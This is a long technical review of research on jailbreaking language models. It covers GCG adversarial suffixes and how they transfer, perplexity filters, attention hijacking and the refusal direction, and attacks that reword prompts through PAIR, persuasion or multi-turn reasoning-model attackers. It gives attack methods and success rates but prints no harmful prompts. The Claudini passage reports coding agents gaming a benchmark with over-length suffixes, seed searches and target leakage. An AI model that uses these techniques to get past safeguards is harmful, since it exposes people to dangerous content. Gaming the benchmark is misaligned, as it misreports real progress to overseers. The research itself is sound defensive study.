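| Task | Vicuna-7B, AutoPrompt | Vicuna-7B, GCG | Llama 2-7B, AutoPrompt | Llama 2-7B, GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact harmful string | 25% | 88% | 3% | 57% |
| One suffix per request | 95% | 99% | 45% | 56% |
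| One suffix for 25 requests | 96% | 100% | 36% | 88% |
| The same suffix on 100 new requests | 98% | 98% | 35% | 84% |

Vicuna was so easy to jailbreak that the older method did nearly as well as GCG, but the difference was clear on Llama 2. Oddly, a single suffix for 25 requests worked better on Llama 2 than a separate suffix for each request. The high success rates on new requests suggest that the search had found something general about the model rather than a suffix that only worked on the original 25.

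### The original transfer results

For the transfer test, the researchers optimised two suffixes on the 7B and 13B versions of Vicuna and a third on both Vicunas plus two sizes of another open model, Guanaco. They tried these on hosted models with 388 new requests:

| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
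| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Success with any of these four | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

These results are for 2023 models. Zou and colleagues warned the companies before publication and expected the published examples to stop working. The last row, which people usually quote, counts up to four tries per request. Google's PaLM 2 got more tries, because the researchers sampled eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any complied.

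The GPT models may also have been unusually easy targets. Vicuna was trained on conversations with ChatGPT, so it is partly a copy of GPT-3.5, and attacks on image models were already known to transfer well from a copy to its original. The source models were not copied from Claude in this way, and Claude's chat interface appeared to filter inputs before they reached the model.

Transfer to hosted models improved in the first half of a run, then declined while the loss on the source models kept falling, which suggests that the suffix was overfitting to those models. The long joined suffix did worse than the short ones on GPT-4, which often could not interpret the input and replied with a request for clarification.

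### Perplexity filters

A GCG suffix usually looks like gibberish, so a simple defence is to check whether the prompt reads like normal text. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

If a model gives each token of a fluent question a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10. Suppose the bread question has ten such tokens and an attacker adds 20 random-looking ones, each with a probability of 0.0001. The perplexity of the whole prompt rises to about 1,000.

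Jain and colleagues tested a filter that rejects any prompt whose perplexity exceeds the highest found among the ordinary AdvBench requests. On four of the five open models they used, no prompt with a GCG suffix got through, and on the fifth 1% did. A second version of the filter, which checks the text in windows of ten tokens, blocked them all. Windows help when the prompt is long. If the same 20 improbable tokens sit in a fluent text of 400 tokens, the overall perplexity is only about 14, but the windows that contain them still have high perplexity.

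The attacker can respond by searching for a suffix that reads more naturally. Jain and colleagues added perplexity to the loss:

L = (1 − α) · L_target + α · L_perplexity

With α at 0.1, the suffixes almost always passed the simple filter, but only about a fifth passed the windowed one. At higher values of α, the attack stopped working. A shorter suffix of ten tokens did best, with a 52% success rate before filtering and a 32% chance of passing the windowed filter. Attacks on image models easily meet a second goal like this. The researchers said only that their filter held up against the text optimisers of the time, and better ones might get past it. Spreading the tokens out may also help attacks get past filters. Jeong and colleagues report success rates 42% higher than those of ordinary attacks when an input filter is in place.

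The larger problem in practice is false alarms. On a set of ordinary instructions, the simple filter rejected an average of 6.3% and the windowed filter 8.9%, rising to 16% with one of the models. These rates are too high for a working chatbot. Jain and colleagues suggest sending suspicious prompts for further checks instead of rejecting them, much like the first screen in Anthropic's later classifiers, which takes little compute. Perplexity filters also offer no protection against jailbreaks written in fluent prose.

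### Transfer to later models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the transfer experiment with 13 open models. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little to GPT-4. Transfer among the open models was inconsistent and depended a lot on how the target had learned to refuse. Suffixes often worked on models that had only learned to imitate example answers, but mostly failed on models that had gone through preference learning. For three of the preference-trained models (Gemma-7B, Llama 2-7B and one version of Starling-7B), the average gain from adding a suffix was zero.

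Suffixes did not transfer even between closely related models. Those optimised on Llama 2-7B failed on Llama 2-13B, and vice versa. When Meade and colleagues optimised three suffixes on both models together, two of the three got no harmful replies from either. This is hard to reconcile with the 84% success rate that Zou and colleagues had reported for Llama 2-7B. The difference may be partly due to how replies were judged, since Zou and colleagues matched phrases and Meade and colleagues used a trained classifier. Meade and colleagues also chose a more varied set of requests, and found that most GCG runs on these models didn't produce a good suffix. GCG can also perform poorly on newer open models. In *AnchorRep* (2026), GCG run directly on each target succeeded on 5% of requests with Llama-3-8B but 77% with Mistral.

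Small changes to a model can stop a suffix from working. *Snare* (2026) reports that suffixes that worked well on a base model had no success on versions of it adapted with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights.

Since 2023, GCG has continued to work on GPT-3.5 but has mostly failed on later hosted models. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), it succeeded on 98.3% of single attempts with GPT-3.5, 12.7% with GPT-4o and 1.3% with Claude Sonnet 4. In another rerun, discussed under information overload, the success rate on GPT-4o was 4%. Better optimisers haven't changed this much. *TAO-Attack* (2026) improved the search, and its suffixes, optimised on Vicuna, reached 82% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models "the absolute numbers remain low".

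The best evidence on the other side comes from *SALSA*, in which Rajput and colleagues (2026) trained a small generator on 1,686 suffixes that GCG had already found on three open models, rather than searching for each new suffix individually. The generator produces new suffixes in a fraction of a second, whereas GCG took about six minutes per request in their tests. With 100 suffixes per request, the attack succeeded on 99% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 45% of requests to GPT-4o, compared with 22% on GPT-4o for the best rival generator.

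The 45% success rate depends heavily on allowing 100 tries per request. If every request were equally easy, a success rate of about 0.6% per suffix would produce it. Rajput and colleagues varied the number of tries on Llama 2-13B, and succeeded on 5% of requests with one suffix and 96% with 100. Still, an attacker who can make suffixes this easily may not mind that most of them fail, provided the service allows 100 versions of the same request.

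Hofer and colleagues tested newer models, though again with prompt injection. They took strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them on other models without further optimisation. The strings succeeded between 22% and 36% of the time on larger Qwen3 models, but the rate dropped steeply on other model families, to at most 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and less than 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These rates don't apply directly to jailbreaking, where safety training against harmful requests plays a larger part.

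Suffixes also seem to transfer better from models that are harder to jailbreak to easier ones than in the other direction. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025), Ball, Hasrati and colleagues made 10,000 GCG suffixes for each of four open models. Suffixes from Llama 3.2, which is harder to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen 2.5 than Qwen's did on Llama. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports the same asymmetry in a public prompt injection contest, with attacks that didn't come from gradients. None of the attacks that had beaten the open model Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5, while attacks that had beaten Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on between 12% and 69% of tries, depending on the target. This makes an open model with strong refusals a more useful source of suffixes for attackers than a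 weak one.

CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* is a September 2026 interview with Matt Fredrikson, who co-wrote the GCG paper and now runs the security company Gray Swan AI. The outlet's summary is more alarming, mentioning jailbreaks from small open-weight models that "transferred straight to frontier systems". It gives no models, dates or success rates and may well refer to the 2023 results, so it is weak evidence against the measured failures on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But those models are no longer the newest, and none of these experiments tried GCG suffixes on the frontier models of late 2026.

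### Coding agents that improve the optimiser

More than 30 attacks now derive from GCG, and most of them change how the search proposes or selects tokens. *Claudini* (2026) describes an attempt to have AI agents continue this work. The agents wrote and revised the algorithms that search for suffixes, rather than writing the suffixes themselves.

The main agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. It received the code and results of 33 published methods and a script for scoring new ones. In each round it read the earlier results, wrote a new variant, ran it on a cluster and used the score to decide what to try next. Every method got the same compute budget, 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations per attack in the main experiment, so no variant could win by running longer.

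The optimiser had to find 15 input tokens that would make a model output ten tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary. The task involved no harmful requests. A natural target such as "Sure, here is how to bake a loaf of bread" is easier to elicit because the phrase is already fairly likely. Random targets remove this advantage, so the score reflects how good the search is. The agent worked on Qwen-2.5-7B, then Llama 2-7B, then Gemma-7B, and moved on whenever progress stalled.

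For comparison, the researchers tuned the settings of 25 existing methods with Optuna, a standard automatic tuning tool, giving each method 100 trials. These are the losses on Qwen-2.5-7B for the strongest existing method and for the best method from two of the agents:

| Method | Loss on training targets | Loss on new targets |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest existing method, original settings | 3.78 | 4.02 |
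| The same method tuned with Optuna | 1.70 | 2.45 |
| Best method from Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Best method from Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

The agents depended on earlier human work. Opus 4.6 reached a best training loss of 0.12 when it started with the full library, but only 2.12 when it started with GCG alone, which was worse than what Optuna got from the best existing method. GPT-5.5 did worse in both conditions, reaching 1.06 with the library and 6.03 with GCG alone. The agents that started with GCG alone still had internet access, and Opus used it to find another published method, so it would probably have done worse than 2.12 unaided.

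The winning algorithms support the same interpretation. Opus built its best one by combining parts of published methods and then making dozens of small changes to the settings. The new ideas were mostly ways to get a stalled search moving again, such as replacing a few tokens at random after a long run without improvement. *Claudini* attributes this partly to the set-up, in which an agent could only launch complete attack runs and had little chance to study why one failed.

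Some of the agents' apparent progress was cheating. The input was longer than the target, so GPT-5.5 put the target into the starting input, which lowered the loss without improving the search. The researchers excluded that version. In a separate experiment, after Claude stopped finding real improvements, it used longer suffixes than the rules allowed and searched for favorable random seeds. The training loss fell sharply, but performance on new targets did not improve.

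The legitimate methods carried over to other tasks. The researchers applied them to prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist it. The attack had to make the model output one fixed word. The best agent-written methods succeeded every time, compared with 82% for the best tuned baseline, although the agents had never worked on that model. Further experiments produced optimisers that beat the existing ones against an open-weight safeguard model.

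In these experiments the algorithm transferred, but each suffix was still optimised on the model it attacked. An attacker needs the target's weights to use the new methods this way, so they increase the risk mainly for open-weight models and for any open safeguard model that a developer puts in front of a closed one. The new methods may not produce suffixes that transfer better to closed models, since the overfitting in the original GCG runs showed that a lower loss on the source model does not guarantee better transfer.

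## What an adversarial suffix does inside the model

GCG finds strings that make an agreeable reply more likely, but it doesn't show why they work. Researchers have looked for the reason inside small open models, where they can read and alter the numbers a model computes while producing its reply.

A language model holds a list of numbers, called activations, for every token in its input, and updates these lists layer by layer. Attention is the only step that moves information between tokens. In each layer, several attention heads assign weights to the earlier tokens and add a weighted mix of those tokens' information to the current one. A model can refuse the bread question only if attention carries information about the bread to the position where the model chooses the first word of its reply.

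That place is the last template token. Template tokens are fixed tokens that chat software adds after the user's message to mark where the reply begins. In a suffix attack, the order is request, suffix, template tokens, reply.

### Attention hijacking

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma 2 2B in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. The suffixes came from 300 runs, each aimed at a single request, and included strings from intermediate steps. The researchers tried each suffix on 741 harmful instructions, almost 900,000 prompts in total. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the strongest worked on between 20% and 60%.

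To find out which route mattered, they took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked attention from the suffix to one group of later tokens at a time, in every layer. When they cut the suffix off from the template tokens, nearly every attack failed. Cutting it off from the opening words of the reply only occasionally made an attack fail.

The suffix must do more than get the model to start its reply with "Sure". Ben-Tov and colleagues wrote an agreeable opening into the reply themselves and blocked the same route again. With most suffixes, more than 60% of the attacks still failed, even though the model no longer had to produce the opening itself.

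In the second test, the researchers instead tried to make failed attacks succeed. They matched 300 failed attacks with successful attacks on the same instructions. They then ran each failed prompt again, but replaced the attention outputs at the template tokens with those from the successful run. The jailbreak then succeeded in most cases, and also replacing the outputs at the first few reply tokens raised the success rate only slightly. This test is less specific than the first, because attention outputs at the template tokens carry information from the whole prompt, not just the suffix.

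To measure how much each part of the prompt contributes, Ben-Tov and colleagues defined a dominance score. Let y be everything that attention adds to the last template token in one layer, and y_T the part that comes from a group of tokens T. The score is

D(T) = ⟨y_T, y⟩ / ‖y‖²

The numerator is a dot product, which is large when y_T is long and points the same way as y. The scores of all the tokens add up to 1. In an invented example, the suffix contributes (3, 1), the bread question (0, 1) and everything else (1, 0). These add up to (4, 2), which has a squared length of 20. The suffix scores (3·4 + 1·2)/20 = 0.7, the question 0.1 and the rest 0.2.

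The researchers compared GCG suffixes with random words, irrelevant facts, style instructions and two kinds of pushy handwritten instruction, one of which was a jailbreak. In the upper half of the layers, the GCG suffixes scored over 1.5 times as high as the others, while the harmful request's score fell sharply, an effect the researchers call hijacking.

Suffixes that hijacked more strongly also worked on more instructions. The rank correlation was 0.55 at layer 20 across 350 suffixes on Gemma, and 0.62 at layer 21 in a check with 100 suffixes on Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The pattern held even among attempts that ended in refusal, so it isn't just a side effect of success. The correlations are moderate, so other properties of a suffix must matter too.

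Ben-Tov and colleagues provided stronger evidence than a correlation by changing GCG's loss to favour attention from the suffix to the template tokens. The share of instructions that an average suffix worked on rose from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma and from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 35.1% to 38.6% on Qwen.

They also tried weakening the route as a defence. At the template tokens, they found the 1% of attention links from the user's message with the highest weights, and cut their strength to a tenth. The method doesn't need to know where the suffix is, or whether there is one. They tested it on 1,500 GCG prompts per model, chosen so that 60% succeeded without the defence:

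| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Change in score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 60.0% | 9.3% | −1.0 points |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 60.0% | 16.3% | −0.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.7% | −0.6 points |

The attack prompts were static, so the results don't tell us how the defence would fare against suffixes optimised with it in place.

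Attention may also matter less when the adversarial tokens come before the request. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) used GCG to optimise such prefixes, which succeeded on 60% of requests with Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with 45% for suffixes. In successful prefix attacks, attention in most layers stayed mainly on the request. *Beyond Suffixes* measured attention from the reply's opening words, whereas Ben-Tov and colleagues measured contributions to the last template token, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Still, a jailbreak doesn't always need to draw most of the later layers' attention away from the request. However, *Attention Slipping* (2025) reports that attention to the unsafe part of a request falls under several kinds of jailbreak, so the effect may extend beyond GCG.

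### Safety training and the first few words

Hijacking explains how a suffix reaches the start of the reply, but not why so much depends on the start. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base versions, which had only been through pretraining. They took 330 harmful instructions, each with a harmful answer from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo, and fed the answers to both versions. At each position k they measured how far the two versions' predictions for the next token differed:

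Dₖ = Σᵥ p_chat(v) · log[p_chat(v) / p_base(v)]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and both probabilities depend on the instruction and the answer so far. Dₖ is 0 when the two predictions are identical. Dₖ was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that, so safety training had changed how the model starts an answer far more than how it continues one. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

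The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so lowering the first one is enough to make the answer rare. For example, a base model might begin the bread answer with "First, mix" 60% of the time and go on to give the full recipe in 90% of those cases. If training cuts the 60% to 0.1% but leaves the 90% unchanged, the model will almost never give the recipe. But an attacker who gets the model to begin with "First, mix" will still receive the recipe 90% of the time.

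Base models behave much more safely when someone writes the start of a refusal for them. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions. Starting its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the figure to 2.1%. The model had learned in pretraining that, in ordinary text, a speaker who apologizes and declines to provide something rarely goes on to provide it.

Qi and colleagues suggest that standard training encourages the shortcut. People who write example answers don't start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with refusals rarely produces a harmful opening, so it gets little training in recovering from one.

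They then gave the Llama 2 chat model that practice. They fine-tuned it on 256 harmful requests, half the time placing up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal, along with ordinary instructions to preserve its other behaviour. Success rates before and after were:

| Attack on Llama 2 7B Chat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
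| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, on the 330 instructions | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, on AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |

The training nearly stopped attacks that supply the opening, but GCG still worked on almost a fifth of the requests. This fits the blocking test on Gemma, where suffixes still mattered after the researchers supplied an agreeable opening.

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, studied attacks that supply the opening words of the model's reply. A linear probe on the last prompt token classified the requests as harmful even when the model complied. The attack can't change that token's activations, because the supplied words come after it. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, Kwon added the harm signal back during the reply. Adding it over the first half of a short window raised refusals to 42%, about the same as adding it over the whole window.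 Adding it over the second half produced only 6%, even at double strength. The start of the reply therefore matters beyond its first token.

Blocking attention to the supplied words also reduced harmful continuations in a base model, from 64% to 25%. This suggests that the attack relies mostly on the model's ordinary tendency to continue a text, rather than on switching off a special safety mechanism. Kwon is an independent researcher working alone and worked mostly on very small models, though the base-model result also held at 7 billion parameters.

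Unlike a supplied opening, a suffix comes before the template tokens that introduce the reply, so it can change the activations at those tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) indicates why this matters. It inserted the same kind of tokens partway through a harmful answer and found that the activations there signaled harm much more clearly than the activations at the answer's own tokens.

The depth of safety training also depends on the method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as much in total as a standard form of preference learning. The difference persisted between tokens 20 and 100 of the reply, where suppression across three models averaged 9.0 with staged training and 3.3 with the standard method.

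### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, asked what in the activations produces a refusal. They studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each, they averaged the activations at a template token over 128 harmful instructions and again over 128 harmless ones, and took the difference:

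r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless

They computed this for every layer and template token, then kept the version that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions. The result is a direction in activation space, and prompts differ in how far their activations lie along it.

When the researchers removed the component of the activations along r, refusals of 100 harmful instructions fell sharply in every family of models. Adding r to the activations for harmless instructions made the models start refusing them. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. In some models, the effect of removing r depended on the set-up. With r removed, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of requests in another benchmark when it ran without its default system prompt, but only 22.6% when it ran with it.

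Arditi and colleagues then tested an adversarial suffix on Qwen 1.8B by running 128 harmful instructions alone, with the suffix, and with random suffixes of the same length. Activation along the refusal direction was high for the harmful instructions alone and stayed high with random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level of harmless instructions. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally attended to the request, but adding the adversarial suffix shifted their attention to the suffix. This is the most direct evidence linking hijacking to refusal, but it comes from one suffix and one model.

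Ball and colleagues ran a much larger test, using their four sets of 10,000 suffixes to predict when a suffix would work on a request it wasn't made for. On all four models, the further a suffix pushed activations away from the refusal direction, the more likely it was to succeed. The size of this push was the strongest predictor on three of the models, but on Vicuna the request's own position along the refusal direction mattered more. Although the push predicted success, changing GCG to favour suffixes with a larger push on Llama 3.2 raised the success rate on a set of 20 requests only from 1.4% to 2.1%.

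Other jailbreaks seem to affect the same direction. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, tested six attacks, including GCG and rewording by an attacker model, and found that all of them reduced activation along it, by up to 83%. They then trained models to keep refusing after each direction found so far was removed. This lowered the attacks' average success rate to 1.6%, which suggests that models rely on one direction because of ordinary training and that developers can change this.

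Refusal involves more than one direction, despite the title of the 2024 paper. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found sets of up to five independent directions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3, and any mixture of the directions in a set could control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found them clearly different. Yet adding any of them made the model refuse more in much the same way, and the choice of direction mostly affected the wording of the refusal. With the safety direction removed, the model still refused many unclear or impossible requests.

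The basic result extends to a larger model. In *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, Shi, Chen and Shen (2026) removed a refusal direction from GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model with 320 billion parameters. Refusals fell by 41 to 89 percentage points across seven benchmarks, though the model still refused some requests involving violence, sexual content and hate. The experiments didn't include suffixes.

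### How the three accounts fit together

The findings describe successive steps in one process. In an ordinary refusal, attention carries information about the harmful request to the template tokens, activation along the refusal direction rises, and the model opens with an apology. A strong suffix supplies most of what attention adds to the template tokens, so the request contributes less, activation along the refusal direction stays low, and the model opens by agreeing. The model usually goes on to answer because safety training has little effect on the later tokens of the response.

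The first part of this account has the best support, since blocking the route from suffix to template tokens stops the attack. The link between hijacking and the refusal direction is less certain. Ben-Tov and colleagues mainly measured how much the suffix contributes, not which directions it strengthens or how the rest of each layer is involved. Arditi and colleagues also caution that their direction could represent something like "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself. The last part of the account is also incomplete, because suffixes still help when someone else has already supplied the agreeable opening.

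Newer open models show a similar change. *From Stories to Features* (2026) used a faster version of GCG on several models, including Qwen3-8B, and examined activations at the last special token before the reply. The suffixes moved these activations towards concepts that the researchers had labelled "harmful-content generation" and "secret disclosure", among others.

All the detailed evidence on suffixes comes from GCG and its close variants, tested on open models with at most 13 billion parameters. Outside researchers can't run these tests on frontier models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google without access to their activations, and GCG suffixes mostly fail on recent hosted models anyway. Models that reason before they answer may also work differently, because they begin by writing a chain of thought and can still refuse after an agreeable start there.

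## Requests reworded by another language model

GCG needs a model's weights, and its suffixes mostly fail on recent hosted models. An attacker who can only send text to a chatbot can instead reword the request in ordinary language. People first did this by hand, which took time and imagination. Since 2023, researchers have used a second language model, called the attacker model, to reword requests.

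### PAIR

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, introduced Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR). The attacker model starts with a description of the goal, and the attack then repeats four steps:

1. The attacker model proposes a prompt.
2. The target model replies to it.
3. A judge scores the reply as a success (1) or a failure (0).
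4. After a failure, the attacker model receives the prompt, the reply and the score, and writes a revised prompt.

With the bread question, a run might go like this:

| Round | Prompt | Target's reply | Score | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Version A of the question | A refusal | 0 | The attacker model writes version B |
| 2 | Version B | A short history of bread | 0 | The attacker model writes version C, closer to the original question |
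| 3 | Version C | A bread recipe | 1 | The attack stops |

The attacker model can draw on the whole exchange, but the target receives each prompt as the start of a new conversation.

Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these exchanges in parallel with at most three rounds each, so each request took at most 90 prompts. GCG needed about 256,000 model evaluations per request in their tests. A successful PAIR attack on Vicuna-13B took about 34 seconds and cost less than three cents, while GCG took almost two hours on a data-centre graphics processor.

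PAIR, using the open model Mixtral 8x7B as the attacker, succeeded on 88% of 100 requests to Vicuna-13B, 73% to Gemini Pro, 51% to GPT-3.5 and 48% to GPT-4. Its success rate was much lower against models with heavier safety training, at 4% for Llama 2-7B, 3% for Claude Instant 1.2 and 0% for Claude 2.1. All of these models are now obsolete.

PAIR's prompts are readable, so perplexity filters catch them less often than GCG's. A filter cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 56% to 3%, but PAIR's only from 88% to 81%. The same filter worked better on GPT-3.5, where it cut PAIR's success rate from 51% to 17%. Both tests were static, since Chao and colleagues found the prompts on an undefended model before adding the filter.

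PAIR's readable prompts also transferred better to GPT-4 than GCG's did. Of the prompts that had worked on Vicuna, 27% of PAIR's and 4% of GCG's also worked on GPT-4, though GCG did slightly better on GPT-3.5. Chao and colleagues think PAIR's prompts transfer because they exploit weaknesses in how models handle meaning, and models trained on similar text probably share those weaknesses.

PAIR may work more because it starts thirty separate exchanges than because it refines its prompts. Those starts give it many chances to succeed before the attacker model receives any feedback. Most successes came in the first or second round of an exchange, and very long exchanges did worse because the attacker model got stuck repeating itself.

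### Does persuasion work on models?

Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, tested whether techniques that influence people also influence language models. They grouped 40 techniques from psychology, marketing and related fields into 13 strategies. The techniques include logical appeals, endorsements by authorities, flattery and threats. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to rewrite any request using a named technique.

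In their first experiment, they sent GPT-3.5 33,600 rewritten prompts covering 42 harmful requests. Logical appeals and endorsements by authorities were among the most effective techniques, with success rates above 60% in some categories of harm. Threats had little effect. The best technique varied with the subject, so a developer couldn't fix the problem by blocking one or two techniques.

For the second experiment, they used 50 requests from AdvBench and tried each technique in a new conversation until one worked. A "trial" meant going through all 40 techniques. Within ten trials, or up to 400 prompts per request, the attack succeeded on at least 92% of requests with Llama 2-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They also compared it with other attacks, allowing three trials:

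| Attack | Llama 2-7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive rewording | 68% | 86% | 88% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 30% | 42% | 54% | 4% | 4% |
| GCG | 16% | 86% | 0% | 0% | 4% |

PAIR's 30% success rate on Llama 2 is far above the 4% that Chao and colleagues reported, but the two studies used different requests, judges and numbers of attempts.

Zeng and colleagues also tested defences that alter the prompt before the target model receives it. Having a model paraphrase each prompt reduced the ten-trial success rate from 92% to 34% on Llama 2 but only to 60% on GPT-4. Paraphrasing can destroy a gibberish suffix but tends to keep an argument intact.

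These results show that the rewritten prompts worked, but not how much of the effect came from persuasion. Four hundred rewordings give a model many chances to comply, and there was no comparison with 400 neutral rewordings. The differences between techniques suggest that the choice of appeal matters, though how much is unclear.

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled test in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*. They took seven principles of persuasion from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author, and wrote pairs of prompts of similar length and tone, only one of which used the principle. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning turned on, how to make six regulated substances. They held 500 conversations for each combination of principle, prompt version, model and substance, or 126,000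 in all.

Persuasion raised average compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. It raised compliance in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and the increase was statistically significant in 19. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that in one comparison an appeal to shared identity raised Haiku's compliance from 6% to 66%.

The researchers deliberately chose substances for which the models sometimes complied and sometimes refused, so the 35.3% baseline doesn't measure how often these models help with dangerous requests in general. Commitment, where the model first answered an easier request, had the largest average effect, raising compliance from 47% to 83%. The two versions being compared there differ in more than persuasion, because the commitment version already contains an example of the model complying.

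An earlier study by the same group found a rise from 33.4% to 72.1% with GPT-4o mini. The newer models seem harder to persuade, and they sometimes identified the tactic in their written reasoning. But the earlier study also included a milder request, to insult the user, so comparing the two studies' figures doesn't show how much models have improved. *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) found that models also differ in which appeals affect them.

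### Reasoning models as attackers

PAIR and persuasive rewording put the whole attack into a single prompt, while a multi-turn jailbreak spreads it over a conversation. The target's earlier replies then become part of the input. *SoK* (2026), a survey of these attacks, counts one as successful if the judge's score reaches a set threshold within the allowed number of turns.

A model's resistance to single prompts does not reliably predict its resistance over several turns. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), four models withstood every single-turn attack tested. An attack that split each request over four turns had success rates on these models ranging from 5% on OLMo to 75.7% on DeepSeek-R1, even with a monitor checking the conversation.

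In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) had reasoning models run jailbreak conversations without human help. The attacker model could plan in its chain of thought, which the target model could not read.

The experiment paired each of four attacker models (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B) with each of nine targets. The 70 harmful requests covered seven areas, including cybercrime, weapons and self-harm. In each conversation, the attacker's system prompt contained one request and advice on how to run the conversation. Every conversation opened with "Hi!" and lasted ten turns. The 36 pairs each went through all 70 requests, producing 2,520 conversations and 25,200 replies from the targets.

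In a harmless version, the attacker model's system prompt would contain the goal of getting a bread recipe. The target would receive only a greeting, some ordinary messages about cooking, and then questions that moved closer to the recipe, each written in response to the target's last reply.

Three models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3) judged every reply on a scale from 0 to 5. A score of 5 meant the reply gave guidance detailed enough for a layperson to follow. The researchers also scored 100 replies themselves, and their averages were close to the judges'. The judges agreed less closely with one another on exact scores. They also weren't fully independent of the experiment, because Gemini 2.5 Flash was both an attacker and a target, and Grok 3 was a target.

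### What the 97% figure counts

The study's headline result is a jailbreak success rate of 97.14%, meaning that 68 of the 70 requests drew at least one reply with the top score across all pairings of attacker and target models. The figure is not the share of conversations that succeeded, or the share of requests that a typical target complied with.

Each request was tried in 36 conversations. If each conversation had an independent 10% chance of success, about 98% of requests would be expected to succeed at least once (1 − 0.9³⁶). The real conversations weren't equally likely to succeed, but the example shows how a high success rate per request can coexist with a low rate per conversation. The top score was rarer still among individual replies, ranging by subject area from 2.31% of replies about drugs to 7.89% of those about cybercrime.

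The figure is easy to misread because the abstract calls it the overall success rate "across all model combinations". Peng and colleagues repeat it in their survey as an "overall success rate" without saying what it is a percentage of.

The results for individual targets are more informative. They still combine all four attacker models, so a request counts if any of the four succeeded. The paper's main text gives this figure for seven of the nine targets:

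| Target model | Requests that got a top-scoring reply (of 70) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63 | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 71.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 50 | 71.4% |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 61.4% |
| o4-mini | 24 | 34.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23 | 32.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2 | 2.9% |

Claude 4 Sonnet resisted the attack best by a wide margin, refusing in about half of its replies. DeepSeek-V3 refused in about 4%. The combined figure does not show how much the seriousness of the attack depends on the model.

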